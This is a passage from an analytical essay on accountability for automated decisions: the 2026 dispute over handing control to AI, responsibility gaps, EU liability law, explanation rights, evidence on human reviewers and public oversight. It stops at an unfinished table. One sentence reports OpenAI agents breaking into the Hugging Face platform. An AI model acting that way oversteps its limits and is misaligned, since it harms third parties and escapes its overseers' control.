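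### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies argued about a broader version of the same question in late 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios article citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. The reasoning she describes resembles Estlund's first four steps. It holds that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone else.

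The report also included past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that when lives or safety are at stake, people will really want to hand the decision to AI. He also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

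Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. According to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, which efficiency cannot justify. He said he opposes letting AI govern society but thinks it is often desirable to let AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He pointed to earlier writings supporting democratic oversight, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks. Axios stood by its report.

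Two of Anthropic's rivals had already spoken against a handover, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI head, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and said he wanted people to have agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei.

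In public, then, all three men reject rule by AI. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task works well for a cancer drug, but the hospital software does both, because completing its task means deciding which towns keep their wards. Unlike a passenger in a self-driving car, who chose the destination and can get out, the town did not choose to lose its money and can't opt out of the budget. Calling for human control doesn't settle the case either, because a minister who signs every allocation the software proposes is formally in control but can tell the town no more about the decision than the engineers can.

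## Who is responsible when the decision-maker feels nothing?

Accountability is a duty to explain and justify decisions to someone who can impose consequences. When software cuts a town's hospital funding, a minister can lose an election over it, even if they can't explain the decision. The software has no office, savings or reputation to lose, and it isn't obvious what a consequence would be for a system without experience.

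### What a sanction needs

Holding people to account relies on three abilities. People can understand reasons, so they can see that an act was wrong and answer for it. They can also change their behavior to avoid a penalty, and they can pay for the damage.

Understanding reasons probably doesn't require feelings. List thinks an entity can bear responsibility if it is a moral agent (it can act on reasons of right and wrong), has reasonable access to the information it needs, and controls which option it takes. He explicitly does not require consciousness. The entity does need to be what Philip Pettit calls "conversable", meaning that others can challenge it with reasons and get reasons back. Current language models can do this in conversation, but they also have to act on their conclusions, which Mythos 5 often failed to do in the AISI test.

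A penalty can deter a system that feels nothing if it sets back a goal the system pursues. If someone subtracted a fine from a petrol station's weekly profit every time its Q-learning program retaliated against a price cut, the program would learn to retaliate less. But this works only while the program is still learning, and only if someone enters the fine. Software also can't pay a penalty itself unless the law lets it own property.

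Some people believe that a wrongdoer deserves to suffer, and many victims want to see remorse. Software that feels nothing can't suffer or feel remorse, though it can write an apology. Danaher calls this kind of shortfall a "retribution gap". It is a real loss, but people harmed by companies already face it.

### Companies as a precedent

A company feels nothing when it pays a fine, but its shares lose value, and directors who fear for their jobs tell the staff to change procedures. Many companies also have compliance departments, whose job is to recognise when a plan is wrong and stop it.

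The law has not always treated companies as responsible. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and sank, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry's operating company. But the courts looked for a guilty individual, and nobody bore legal responsibility on a scale that matched the disaster. List thinks that treating the company itself as responsible might have avoided this, and that treating software as responsible could one day avoid similar outcomes.

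The comparison holds for the ability to act on goals but is weaker for sanctions, because fining Luna would only take money from Andon Labs. In a reply to List, Da Silva's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* points out two further differences. A company consists of its members, some of whom have agreed to answer for it, while nobody is a member of a program. A board also controls its company more closely than anyone controls some medical software, which keeps changing after it is sold. By then its programmers have lost touch with it, and the hospital can't catch every change.

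Changing software, unlike changing a company, does not require the threat of punishment. Engineers can retrain or remove it, provided they know what went wrong. Sanctions must therefore apply to the people who can order the repair.

### A harm with three good excuses

A responsibility gap occurs when a decision causes harm but no person can fairly be blamed for it. List adapts a more exact definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A gap exists when something that can act but can't bear responsibility does something harmful, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and an ordinary person who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

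An invented benefits agency shows how this might happen.

1. A developer sells the agency a program that scores claims for likely fraud and keeps learning from closed cases. The developer has tested it on 200,000 past claims and tells the agency that it wrongly flags about 1 in 100.
2. Outside testers confirm the figure. Officials working alone wrongly flagged 3 in 100, so the agency adopts the program. Every month it rechecks 500 of its 100,000 decisions, chosen at random, and finds about five mistakes.
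3. A fraud ring opens accounts at a small credit union. As investigators close those cases, the program learns to suspect anyone who banks there. The next month it flags 40 honest families on top of its usual mistakes.
4. An official handles one of these claims. The score is high, nothing in the file contradicts it, and the rules tell her to stop payment until an investigator has looked into it. The family misses two months' rent and loses its home.

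The developer tested what it could, and the pattern didn't exist when it sold the program. The agency replaced a worse process and monitored the new one, but 40 extra mistakes raise the expected number of mistakes in its monthly sample only from 5 to 5.2. The official followed a rule and had no information that cast doubt on the score. If a caseworker had cut off 40 families because of where they banked, we would blame the caseworker, but here a program did it, and the program can't recognise that this is unfair.

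Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines make responsibility gaps unavoidable, because their makers can't predict what the machines will do. Christian List doubts that unpredictability is enough to excuse a manufacturer, but he accepts that gaps can occur even when everyone has been careful.

### Somebody switched it on

One objection is that people are always responsible, because they build, own and operate every such system. List's comparison with parents and their adult children may answer this for the program's choice of families, but the agency itself chose the rule of stopping payments first and investigating afterwards. It kept that rule even though it knew the program would wrongly flag about 1,000 claims a month, if not which ones. The agency's excuse applies to the credit union but doesn't justify the rule.

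*Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* (Sill, 2026) uses a similar example: software wrongly marks a benefit application as suspicious and delays the money. Sill wants agencies to answer for the AI they use, whether they or a supplier run it. Past government scandals also suggest that true responsibility gaps are rare. Officials had legal warnings about Robodebt before it began, and Dutch officials ignored warnings about the childcare benefits scheme. Some people had acted wrongly in both cases, but it was still hard to hold anyone responsible.

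Some harms are nobody's fault. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) imagines a freak stampede in a town centre where neither the pedestrians, the police nor the local government did anything wrong. Wanting someone to blame doesn't show that anyone is to blame. List applies this to his own view too, accepting that the wish to close a responsibility gap can't prove that a company or a program is responsible.

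Harmful decisions for which no one can be blamed are probably uncommon. In many cases that seem to be like this, the people who chose the rules around the software can be blamed. Harm that no one has to compensate is a bigger practical problem, because a family harmed by a decision still has to pay its rent, whether or not anyone did wrong.

### A licence or an insurance policy

List proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to bear responsibility or legal representatives have accepted full responsibility for it in advance. Assets, guarantees or insurance would cover fines and compensation. He wants to prevent companies from handing risky decisions to software and then escaping the consequences by blaming the algorithm.

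Engineers could try to build a moral agent by programming rules into it or by training it on examples of good decisions. Rules are easier to check in advance, but nobody has managed to write morality down completely. Training may capture human judgement better, but it is harder to verify. List also mentions an "ethical black box", which would record a system's internal states, like a flight recorder, so investigators could reconstruct a decision. Where moral agency cannot be achieved, he suggests *strict liability*, under which owners or operators pay for any harm the system does, even if they were not at fault.

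Da Silva objects to both conditions. Requiring moral agency could keep useful software off the market. A diagnostic program that makes fewer mistakes than doctors helps patients even if it has no concept of right and wrong, and regulators can test it and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous. Models have become far better at moral reasoning since List wrote in 2021, which brings them closer to meeting his requirement, but a test of reasoning alone would not show that a system meets it.

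Da Silva objects to strict liability as unfair. A responsibility gap exists only if nobody is fully to blame, so filling it means making someone pay as if they were fully to blame when they are not. If that someone is the company that built the system, the arrangement is ordinary corporate liability and isn't specific to AI. Da Silva also knows of no existing strict liability for harms as large as a mistaken military strike. At least for medicine, Da Silva prefers no-fault insurance, which would compensate patients without requiring anyone to accept undeserved blame.

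The fairness argument is stronger against blaming the agency than against making it pay. If the agency saves money by using the program, it seems fair for it to pay for the program's mistakes too, without being blamed for them. Nuclear power is also a counterexample to the point about scale. Since the 1960s, international conventions have made plant operators liable for accidents without proof of fault, usually up to a limit, and required them to carry insurance or other financial security.

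Who compensates the victims also affects how many mistakes an agency makes. Suppose the agency owes €500 to each of the 1,000 people it wrongly flags in a normal month, or €500,000 in total. A second check that costs €200,000 and catches half the mistakes would save it €250,000 in compensation. If a national fund paid the victims instead, the agency would pay for the check and save nothing. An insurance scheme can preserve the incentive to prevent mistakes by charging more to agencies with more claims, but it would then be much like List's proposal.

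List's proposal also leaves open who should accept the liability, and companies may prefer that their customers accept it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers with the losses its AI agent causes. A licence would have to rule out such transfers, at least where the customer can't judge the risk.

### European law in late 2026

The European Union already has strict liability for defective products, and its revised Product Liability Directive extends this to software. It applies to products put on the market after 8 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that, less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the new rules into national law. Twelve other countries had drafts, and five had made no known progress. According to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*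 (2024), the directive covers AI systems and software supplied as an online service, but not open-source software supplied non-commercially.

A manufacturer has to pay even if it was careful, but only if the product was defective and the defect caused the harm. Victims normally have to prove both. When technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both. It can also order a company to present its evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which should help people harmed by opaque software.

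The evicted family would probably still get little. According to ActuIA, a firm that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money, and a missed benefit payment is lost money. The family could claim for psychological injury if doctors recognise it, but they would also have to convince a court that the program was defective even though it made fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced. In many countries, though not in Finland, the developer could also escape liability by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. The directive mainly covers those who make and supply products, so a claim against the agency would depend on national law about the state's mistakes.

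In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue when somebody's fault in building or using AI led to harm, for instance by letting courts presume the causal link. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026 that national governments had been very reluctant and that no agreement was in sight. He said that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and the product rules already do some of what the directive would have done. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, replies that the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating the victim.

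Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens want a new liability law. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay, and wants the law to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, thinks the AI Act is enough. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Sam Altman of OpenAI raised the idea of liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

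The withdrawn directive would have helped victims who couldn't prove a fault, which is a more common problem than a true responsibility gap. It would not have closed such a gap, because it depended on fault. In the benefits case, requiring the agency to repay wrongly stopped money and cover the resulting losses, regardless of fault, would do more than either directive.

### Software as a legal person

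Another idea is to let the software itself pay for the damage it causes. A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties, such as a company. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended exploring a status for advanced robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Such a robot could hold insurance, and a victim could sue it. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* notes that some scholars think owning property would give AI agents a reason to behave well, though it could also help them accumulate power.

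The roboticist Noel Sharkey accused manufacturers of wanting legal personhood for robots to escape responsibility. List replies that a company's personhood doesn't excuse its directors, and that a program's wouldn't excuse the people behind it. But Sharkey's worry is understandable, because a company's shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. If a bank set up its lending software as a legal person with €10,000, and the software caused €2 million of losses, the victims might recover only €10,000. Compulsory insurance would solve this, but it would work just as well if the bank held the policy and the software remained a product.

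List's test for granting a system personhood is whether doing so would serve the people, and perhaps animals, whose interests matter in themselves. He suspects it would not for systems with limited autonomy. That still seems right for government software, since an agency can sign contracts and pay claims without making its program a person.

The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively. In April 2026 Tennessee enacted a law that excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software and any type of machine from the definition of "person" (FastDemocracy). Its sponsors had pointed to robot chief executives and chatbots standing for election (Tennessee House Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, and the bill's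 sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". The sponsor of an Ohio bill wants to outlaw the defence "it wasn't me, the AI did it" (Ohio Capital Journal, *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025).

These laws remove one way to avoid responsibility, but a ban on personhood doesn't by itself decide who pays. In the benefits case, for example, Tennessee's definition would confirm that the family can't sue the program, but it wouldn't establish whom they can sue instead. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that courts can already hold several parties responsible for one harm, and that legislators should clarify liability directly.

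### If a system did have experience

Some of the bills also deny that AI can have experience. Ohio's would declare that no AI system has consciousness or self-awareness. Its sponsor cited the belief that humans bear God's image when asked how he could be sure AI would never develop inner experience. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost objects that none of these laws expires or provides for scientific review. He suggests that legislators could keep the ban on personhood but require that it be renewed after ten years.

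List separates the question of whether software is conscious from the question of its legal status and responsibility, which these bills combine. Software could have legal rights, as companies do, or bear responsibility without feeling anything. Conscious experience also wouldn't be enough to make a system responsible, just as it doesn't make a cat responsible for killing a bird.

Experience could change what people owe the system. List ties rights for one's own sake to experience, so a conscious system would become a candidate for them, and he thinks people would have to ask whether they should create such systems at all. If the benefits program feels nothing, deleting it after the mistake about the credit union is a repair. If it could suffer, the agency would still owe the family its rent, but it would also have to consider whether deletion wronged the program.

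## Do explanations and human review give people real control?

Compensation comes only after a family has lost its home. The family in the benefits example might have kept theirs if the agency had told them why the program flagged them, or if an official had checked the claim properly before stopping the payments. EU law gives people some right to an explanation and to a human reviewer.

### What European law promises

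Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions. Organisations may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

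The word "solely" is the weak point. A bank could claim that it made its own decision after looking at a credit score, while the agency that produced the score could claim that it had only supplied a number. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, closed much of this gap in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on that score.

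In February 2025 the court ruled on what such an agency has to explain. An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. The CJEU's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the agency must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. One suitable way may be to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't make sense of it. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

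The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed the general protection against significant decisions made by software alone. Organisations may now generally make such decisions, with stricter conditions if they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, hear their objections, and provide human intervention on request. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

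The European Commission wants to loosen the EU's ban too. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the member states' early compromise text appeared to drop the change. The governments agreed their position in October 2026, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they had yet to negotiate with the European Parliament, so Article 22 remains unchanged for now.

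*Article 86* of the AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. A person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the software's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a listed high-risk system and the person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that this right may add little to the one in the GDPR. But it also covers decisions an official makes on the basis of a score, so an agency can't avoid it by having an official sign off on the score.

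Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most rules on listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the right before December 2027. People may have to wait longer if a public authority is already using its system by then, because the authority has until August 2030 to comply unless it significantly changes the design.

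### One refusal, explained three ways

Residence permits are among the decisions on the AI Act's list. Suppose an immigration office scores each applicant with weights that software has learned from past cases:

$$\text{score} = 2m + 0.2d - 8k$$

Here *m* is the applicant's savings in thousands of euros, *d* is the number of days they spent in the country last year, and *k* is the number of their dependants. The office requires 60 points for a permit. One applicant has €9,000 in savings, spent 260 days in the country and has two dependent children. She scores 18 + 52 − 16 = 54, so the office refuses her.

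A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in her data that would have changed the decision. She is 6 points short, so the change needed in any one input is 6 divided by its weight: €3,000 more in savings, 30 more days in the country, or one fewer child (0.75, rounded up). The table compares these changes as percentages and in standard deviations, which measure how much applicants typically differ (assumed here to be €6,000, 40 days and one dependant).

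| Input | Now | Enough for a permit | Change in per cent | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | €9,000 | €12,000 | 33% | 0.5 |
| Days in the country | 260 | 290 | 12% | 0.75 |
| Dependants | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1 |

The smallest change is in days if the office measures change in per cent, but in savings if it uses standard deviations. A combination, such as €1,500 and 15 days, would also work. Someone at the office has to choose which change to put in the letter, probably without knowing that the applicant goes abroad to look after her mother, or that a cousin would lend her the money.

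If the office instead disclosed the whole formula, she could check the arithmetic and pick the change that suits her best. She would also learn that each child counts against her as much as €4,000 in missing savings or 40 days abroad, so she would need another €4,000 if she had a third child.

Real models are often too large to disclose in this way, so engineers use methods such as SHAP, which splits the gap between one person's score and the average score into a share for each input. If the average applicant has €12,000, 280 days and one dependant, the average score is 72. Our applicant scores 18 points below that, 6 because of her savings, 4 because of her days and 8 because of her children. SHAP would therefore list her children as the main reason for her low score, while a counterfactual letter might advise her to save more money, and both would be correct.

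Neither explanation gives a reason why children should count against anyone. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) distinguish an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a *justification*, which gives reasons meant to make it acceptable. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that people who want to contest a decision need to know its rationale as well as how the system works.

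Justifying the whole permit system would have to start with its purpose. Suppose the office built the score to predict who will claim benefits within five years, and it refuses 2,000 of 10,000 applicants a year. Before the software existed, officials admitted some people who would have scored equally low, and 70% of them never claimed benefits. The office is therefore turning away about 1,400 people who would have supported themselves to keep out about 600 who would not. It refuses 12% of the 6,000 applicants without dependants and 32% of the 4,000 with them.

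The minister would have to defend those figures in public, explaining why 1,400 mistaken refusals are acceptable and whether a country that wants more children should penalise immigrants for having them. Any voter can have an opinion on these questions without knowing the system's weights.

### Who gains power from an explanation

Pamuk argues that only this kind of public account, which she calls a *system-level justification*, lets citizens contest the power behind automated decisions. She thinks counterfactuals make people depend on the state, and technical disclosure makes them depend on experts.

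She first grants that counterfactuals help. The applicant who learns that €12,000 would be enough can do something she couldn't do before. But the applicant has to take the advice on trust, because she doesn't know the reasons for it or what other changes would have worked. If she badly needs the permit, she will follow the advice. The office has therefore gained some power over how she lives, and she can't tell whether it chose the advice in her interest.

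Pamuk imagines a decision-making system in child protection that gives parents advice on what they must do to keep their child, such as quitting alcohol or moving to a new home. Parents would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. Social workers can make similar demands, but parents can argue with them. Pamuk adds that parents who comply make the system's predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform. The advice also implies that the problem lies with the parent rather than the rule.

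In Pamuk's view, disclosing how a model works gives people technical details that few can follow and leaves out what they would need to interpret them. Explanation methods like SHAP also simplify the model, and the people who apply them choose what to simplify. Somebody then has to explain the results to the public. Officials often don't understand the systems themselves, so they tend to hire outside specialists, often from the company that built the system. These unelected specialists can then steer both officials and the public.

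The officials who bought and use the system have to justify it as a whole. Pamuk wants them to explain why it pursues a particular target, how well it does so, and who gains and loses. They should do this in hearings, legislatures and other places where people can question them and impose consequences.

The standards also have to be political. Courts can check whether a system breaks existing rules on discrimination or fair procedure, but Pamuk thinks machine learning in effect creates new rules, which reward and penalise new groups of people. The public should judge machine learning as it would judge a new budget or a change in welfare benefits. She considers Lazar's standards of proper procedure and authorisation too legalistic.

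### Visas, exam grades and child protection

In March 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media for support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. According to reports, the government revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. Students received no evidence, and the government didn't explain how it used the AI, so it isn't clear how many of these cases involved the software.

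In this case a counterfactual explanation could do harm. If the government told a student that she would have kept her visa if she had left two phrases out of her posts, other students would avoid those phrases, and the explanation would work as a speech code. Disclosure might produce a list of heavily weighted phrases, which in Pamuk's hypothetical example includes verses from the Quran. That would look like bias, but experts would have to work out what it meant. It would be more useful to ask how the developers defined "pro-Hamas", whether they looked as hard for other kinds of extremism, and how many innocent students the government is prepared to expel for each real supporter of terrorism it finds.

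Pamuk's strongest example is the British exam algorithm of 2020. A-levels, the exams that decide university places in most of the UK, were cancelled because of the pandemic. The exam regulator instead calculated grades from each school's past results and each student's rank within the school, and almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected. Good students at large state schools lost the most. The algorithm was an ordinary formula and used no machine learning.

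Telling those students how to raise their predicted grades would have been absurd. According to Pamuk, the effective explanation was the government's account of its own choices, including its wish to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years. People could then connect the losses of state-school students to decisions by named officials. People protested, the government went back to teachers' grades, and the head of the regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts. Yet the algorithm was properly authorised and, Pamuk argues, broke no law, so it would have passed a purely legal test.

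The justification may have contributed little to this success. Hundreds of thousands of students got their grades on the same morning, knew roughly what their teachers had expected, and had parents who vote. Foreign students who lose their visas have none of these advantages. Pamuk accepts that her proposal needs an attentive public and ways to punish officials, but a majority can be attentive and still approve of treating a minority badly. The minister in the permit example might win votes by publishing every figure.

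Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows the limits of openness. When someone reports concerns about a child there, software combines records from welfare, health, housing, court and jail systems into a risk score. A call screener considers the score when deciding whether to send an investigator. The county published its methods and much of its data, commissioned outside evaluations and let a researcher watch the screeners at work.

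The resulting studies reached different conclusions. The designers reported that the tool reduced racial bias, and a county-funded evaluation found no significant racial bias. Other researchers found disparities in its predictions, and the writer Virginia Eubanks argued that it discriminates against the poor. Pamuk objects that the debate has stayed among academics. County officials have never defended their aims and trade-offs in a forum that the affected families could easily reach.

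### What a letter can do that a hearing can't

A refused applicant may need an answer within weeks, but a public debate could take years. If the office has recorded two dependants but her elder child now supports himself, her correct score is 62 and she should get the permit. Only an explanation of her own case would reveal that mistake. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that European consumers can't challenge a wrong decision if they don't know why a company made it.

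People also need explanations so that they can plan. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian and the philosopher Mark Alfano, whose argument Pamuk discusses, point out that an unexplained refusal can disrupt a person's whole life, because they don't know whether to renew a lease, change jobs or leave the country. Rules that people know in advance also influence how they live, but most people would rather know the rules than guess.

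The dependence Pamuk describes is real, but it comes largely from the office choosing a single counterfactual. If the applicant can see the formula, she can work out all the counterfactuals herself and needs neither the office's advice nor an expert. This works for three inputs and perhaps for twenty, but it becomes less realistic as models grow. That is another reason for governments to prefer simple models when these are almost as accurate.

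Individual letters can also help the public judge a system. If several hundred refused applicants compared their letters and found that many mentioned children, they would have evidence against the minister's account and might start a campaign. Pamuk seems right that individual explanations aren't enough to hold a government to account, but the public also needs to check officials' justifications against what happened to people.

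### What reviewers do with a machine's advice

An explanation helps the applicant only if someone can act on her reply. Under most of these laws, that person is a human reviewer, who is supposed to notice the software's mistakes.

Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County seem to have used their own judgment when reviewing a screening tool's recommendations. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated that the tool's recommendations alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated. With the screeners deciding, the gap was 9 points. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues had earlier studied a period when a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

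Human reviewers often failed to correct a biased AI in a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington. The researchers asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. The CVs were of comparable quality, and names and memberships indicated each candidate's race. People working alone or with an unbiased AI chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the AI's recommendations even though they thought them poor.

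Professionals don't reliably do better than the participants in that study, who weren't professional recruiters. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2025 on an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some got advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI.

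Reviewers can also follow advice selectively. In a Dutch experiment with 904 people, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants were more likely to accept a negative prediction about someone when it matched a stereotype about that person's group. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers did not find the same pattern among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. They suggest that the scandal may have made officials more careful.

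Overruling the software more often can make decisions worse. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges, who can override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

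Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, covering 1,891 cases in which a judge either did or did not receive an algorithm's risk assessment before setting bail. The assessment didn't make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. But simply following the algorithm's recommendations would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made, so it was worth having a human decide.

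### When a second look is worth having

The reviewers had different things to work with, so these results conflict less than they seem to. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. A reviewer has to know which decisions to overrule, and people who are worse at the task are usually worse at that too.

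Reviewers can make up for this if they have relevant information that the software lacks. The bail judges who beat the algorithm were more likely to use such information and less likely to overreact to striking events. Allegheny's screeners had heard the caller describe the child's situation. The CV reviewers had nothing comparable, since the candidates' papers looked about equally good.

In the permit office, a reviewer who sees only the three inputs and the score can do little more than repeat the sum. A reviewer who can phone the applicant may learn that her elder child has a job, but that takes time. Reviewing the year's 2,000 refusals would take one official about a month at five minutes each, or a little more than a working year at an hour each. An office that handles 10,000 applications can staff that. The official also needs the authority to reverse a refusal, and some confidence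 that doing so won't count against them.

Even a well-equipped reviewer sees one file at a time. An official could correct the elder child's record without noticing that the system refuses parents nearly three times as often as other people, let alone changing the weight it gives to children. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems and blame front-line staff for the results. He argues that agencies should have to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works.

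The permit office could test its reviewers fairly cheaply. It could mix 100 refusals with known mistakes, and 100 it had checked and found correct, into the real refusals and count how many of each the reviewers reversed. If they caught only 10 of the mistakes, the right to human review would protect applicants very little. If they caught 80 but also reversed 80 of the correct refusals, they would be overturning most refusals whether or not they were correct, and the office would have to ask what purpose the score served.

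## Which public bodies can inspect, correct or stop such a system?

An official who reviews permit refusals can reverse them one at a time, but can't change how many points the software deducts for each child or take it out of use. Other public bodies can, and which ones can act depends mostly on the stage the system has reached. A parliament can forbid a use before anyone writes the code, and a ministry can set conditions when it signs the contract. Auditors and courts usually get involved after the software has handled thousands of cases.

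### Whether to use it at all

An agency can often automate a decision without asking anyone outside the government, because the law treats the software as office equipment. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons thinks an agency that wants to use software to predict who will commit fraud should need a law authorising that particular use. Under such a rule, the Australian government would have had to put income averaging to a vote in parliament before it could start Robodebt.

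The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* gives a reason for the rule. It defines an AI system in civic life as a "sociotechnical embodiment of public policy", meaning the program together with the office that uses it. On this view, a permit score that deducts points for children is an immigration policy, and legislators should debate it as one.

Some legislatures decide in advance whether a system may be used. In 2019 San Francisco banned its city departments from using facial recognition and required them to get the elected board of supervisors' approval for other surveillance technology. In 2024 the city's voters loosened the approval requirement for the police. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI across the union, such as some kinds of social scoring. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, two more bans took effect on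 2 December 2026, one on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and the other on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. These bans all target particular practices, and none keeps AI out of a whole area of government, such as child protection.

### How Canada scores a system

A Canadian federal department must complete an impact assessment and publish the result before it starts using software to make or support a decision about someone. The rule covers ordinary formulas as well as AI, so it would have applied to a system like Robodebt in Canada. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which supports the cabinet committee that oversees spending and administration. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about what the department has done to reduce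 the risk, worth up to 77. Questions about data and about the effects on people account for almost two-thirds of the risk points.

The answers become an impact level in three steps.

1. The tool adds up the risk points.
2. If the department has at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, the tool takes 15% off the risk score.
3. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level.

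The table lists some of the requirements for each level in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government has since amended the directive.

| Level | Score | Outside experts consulted | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
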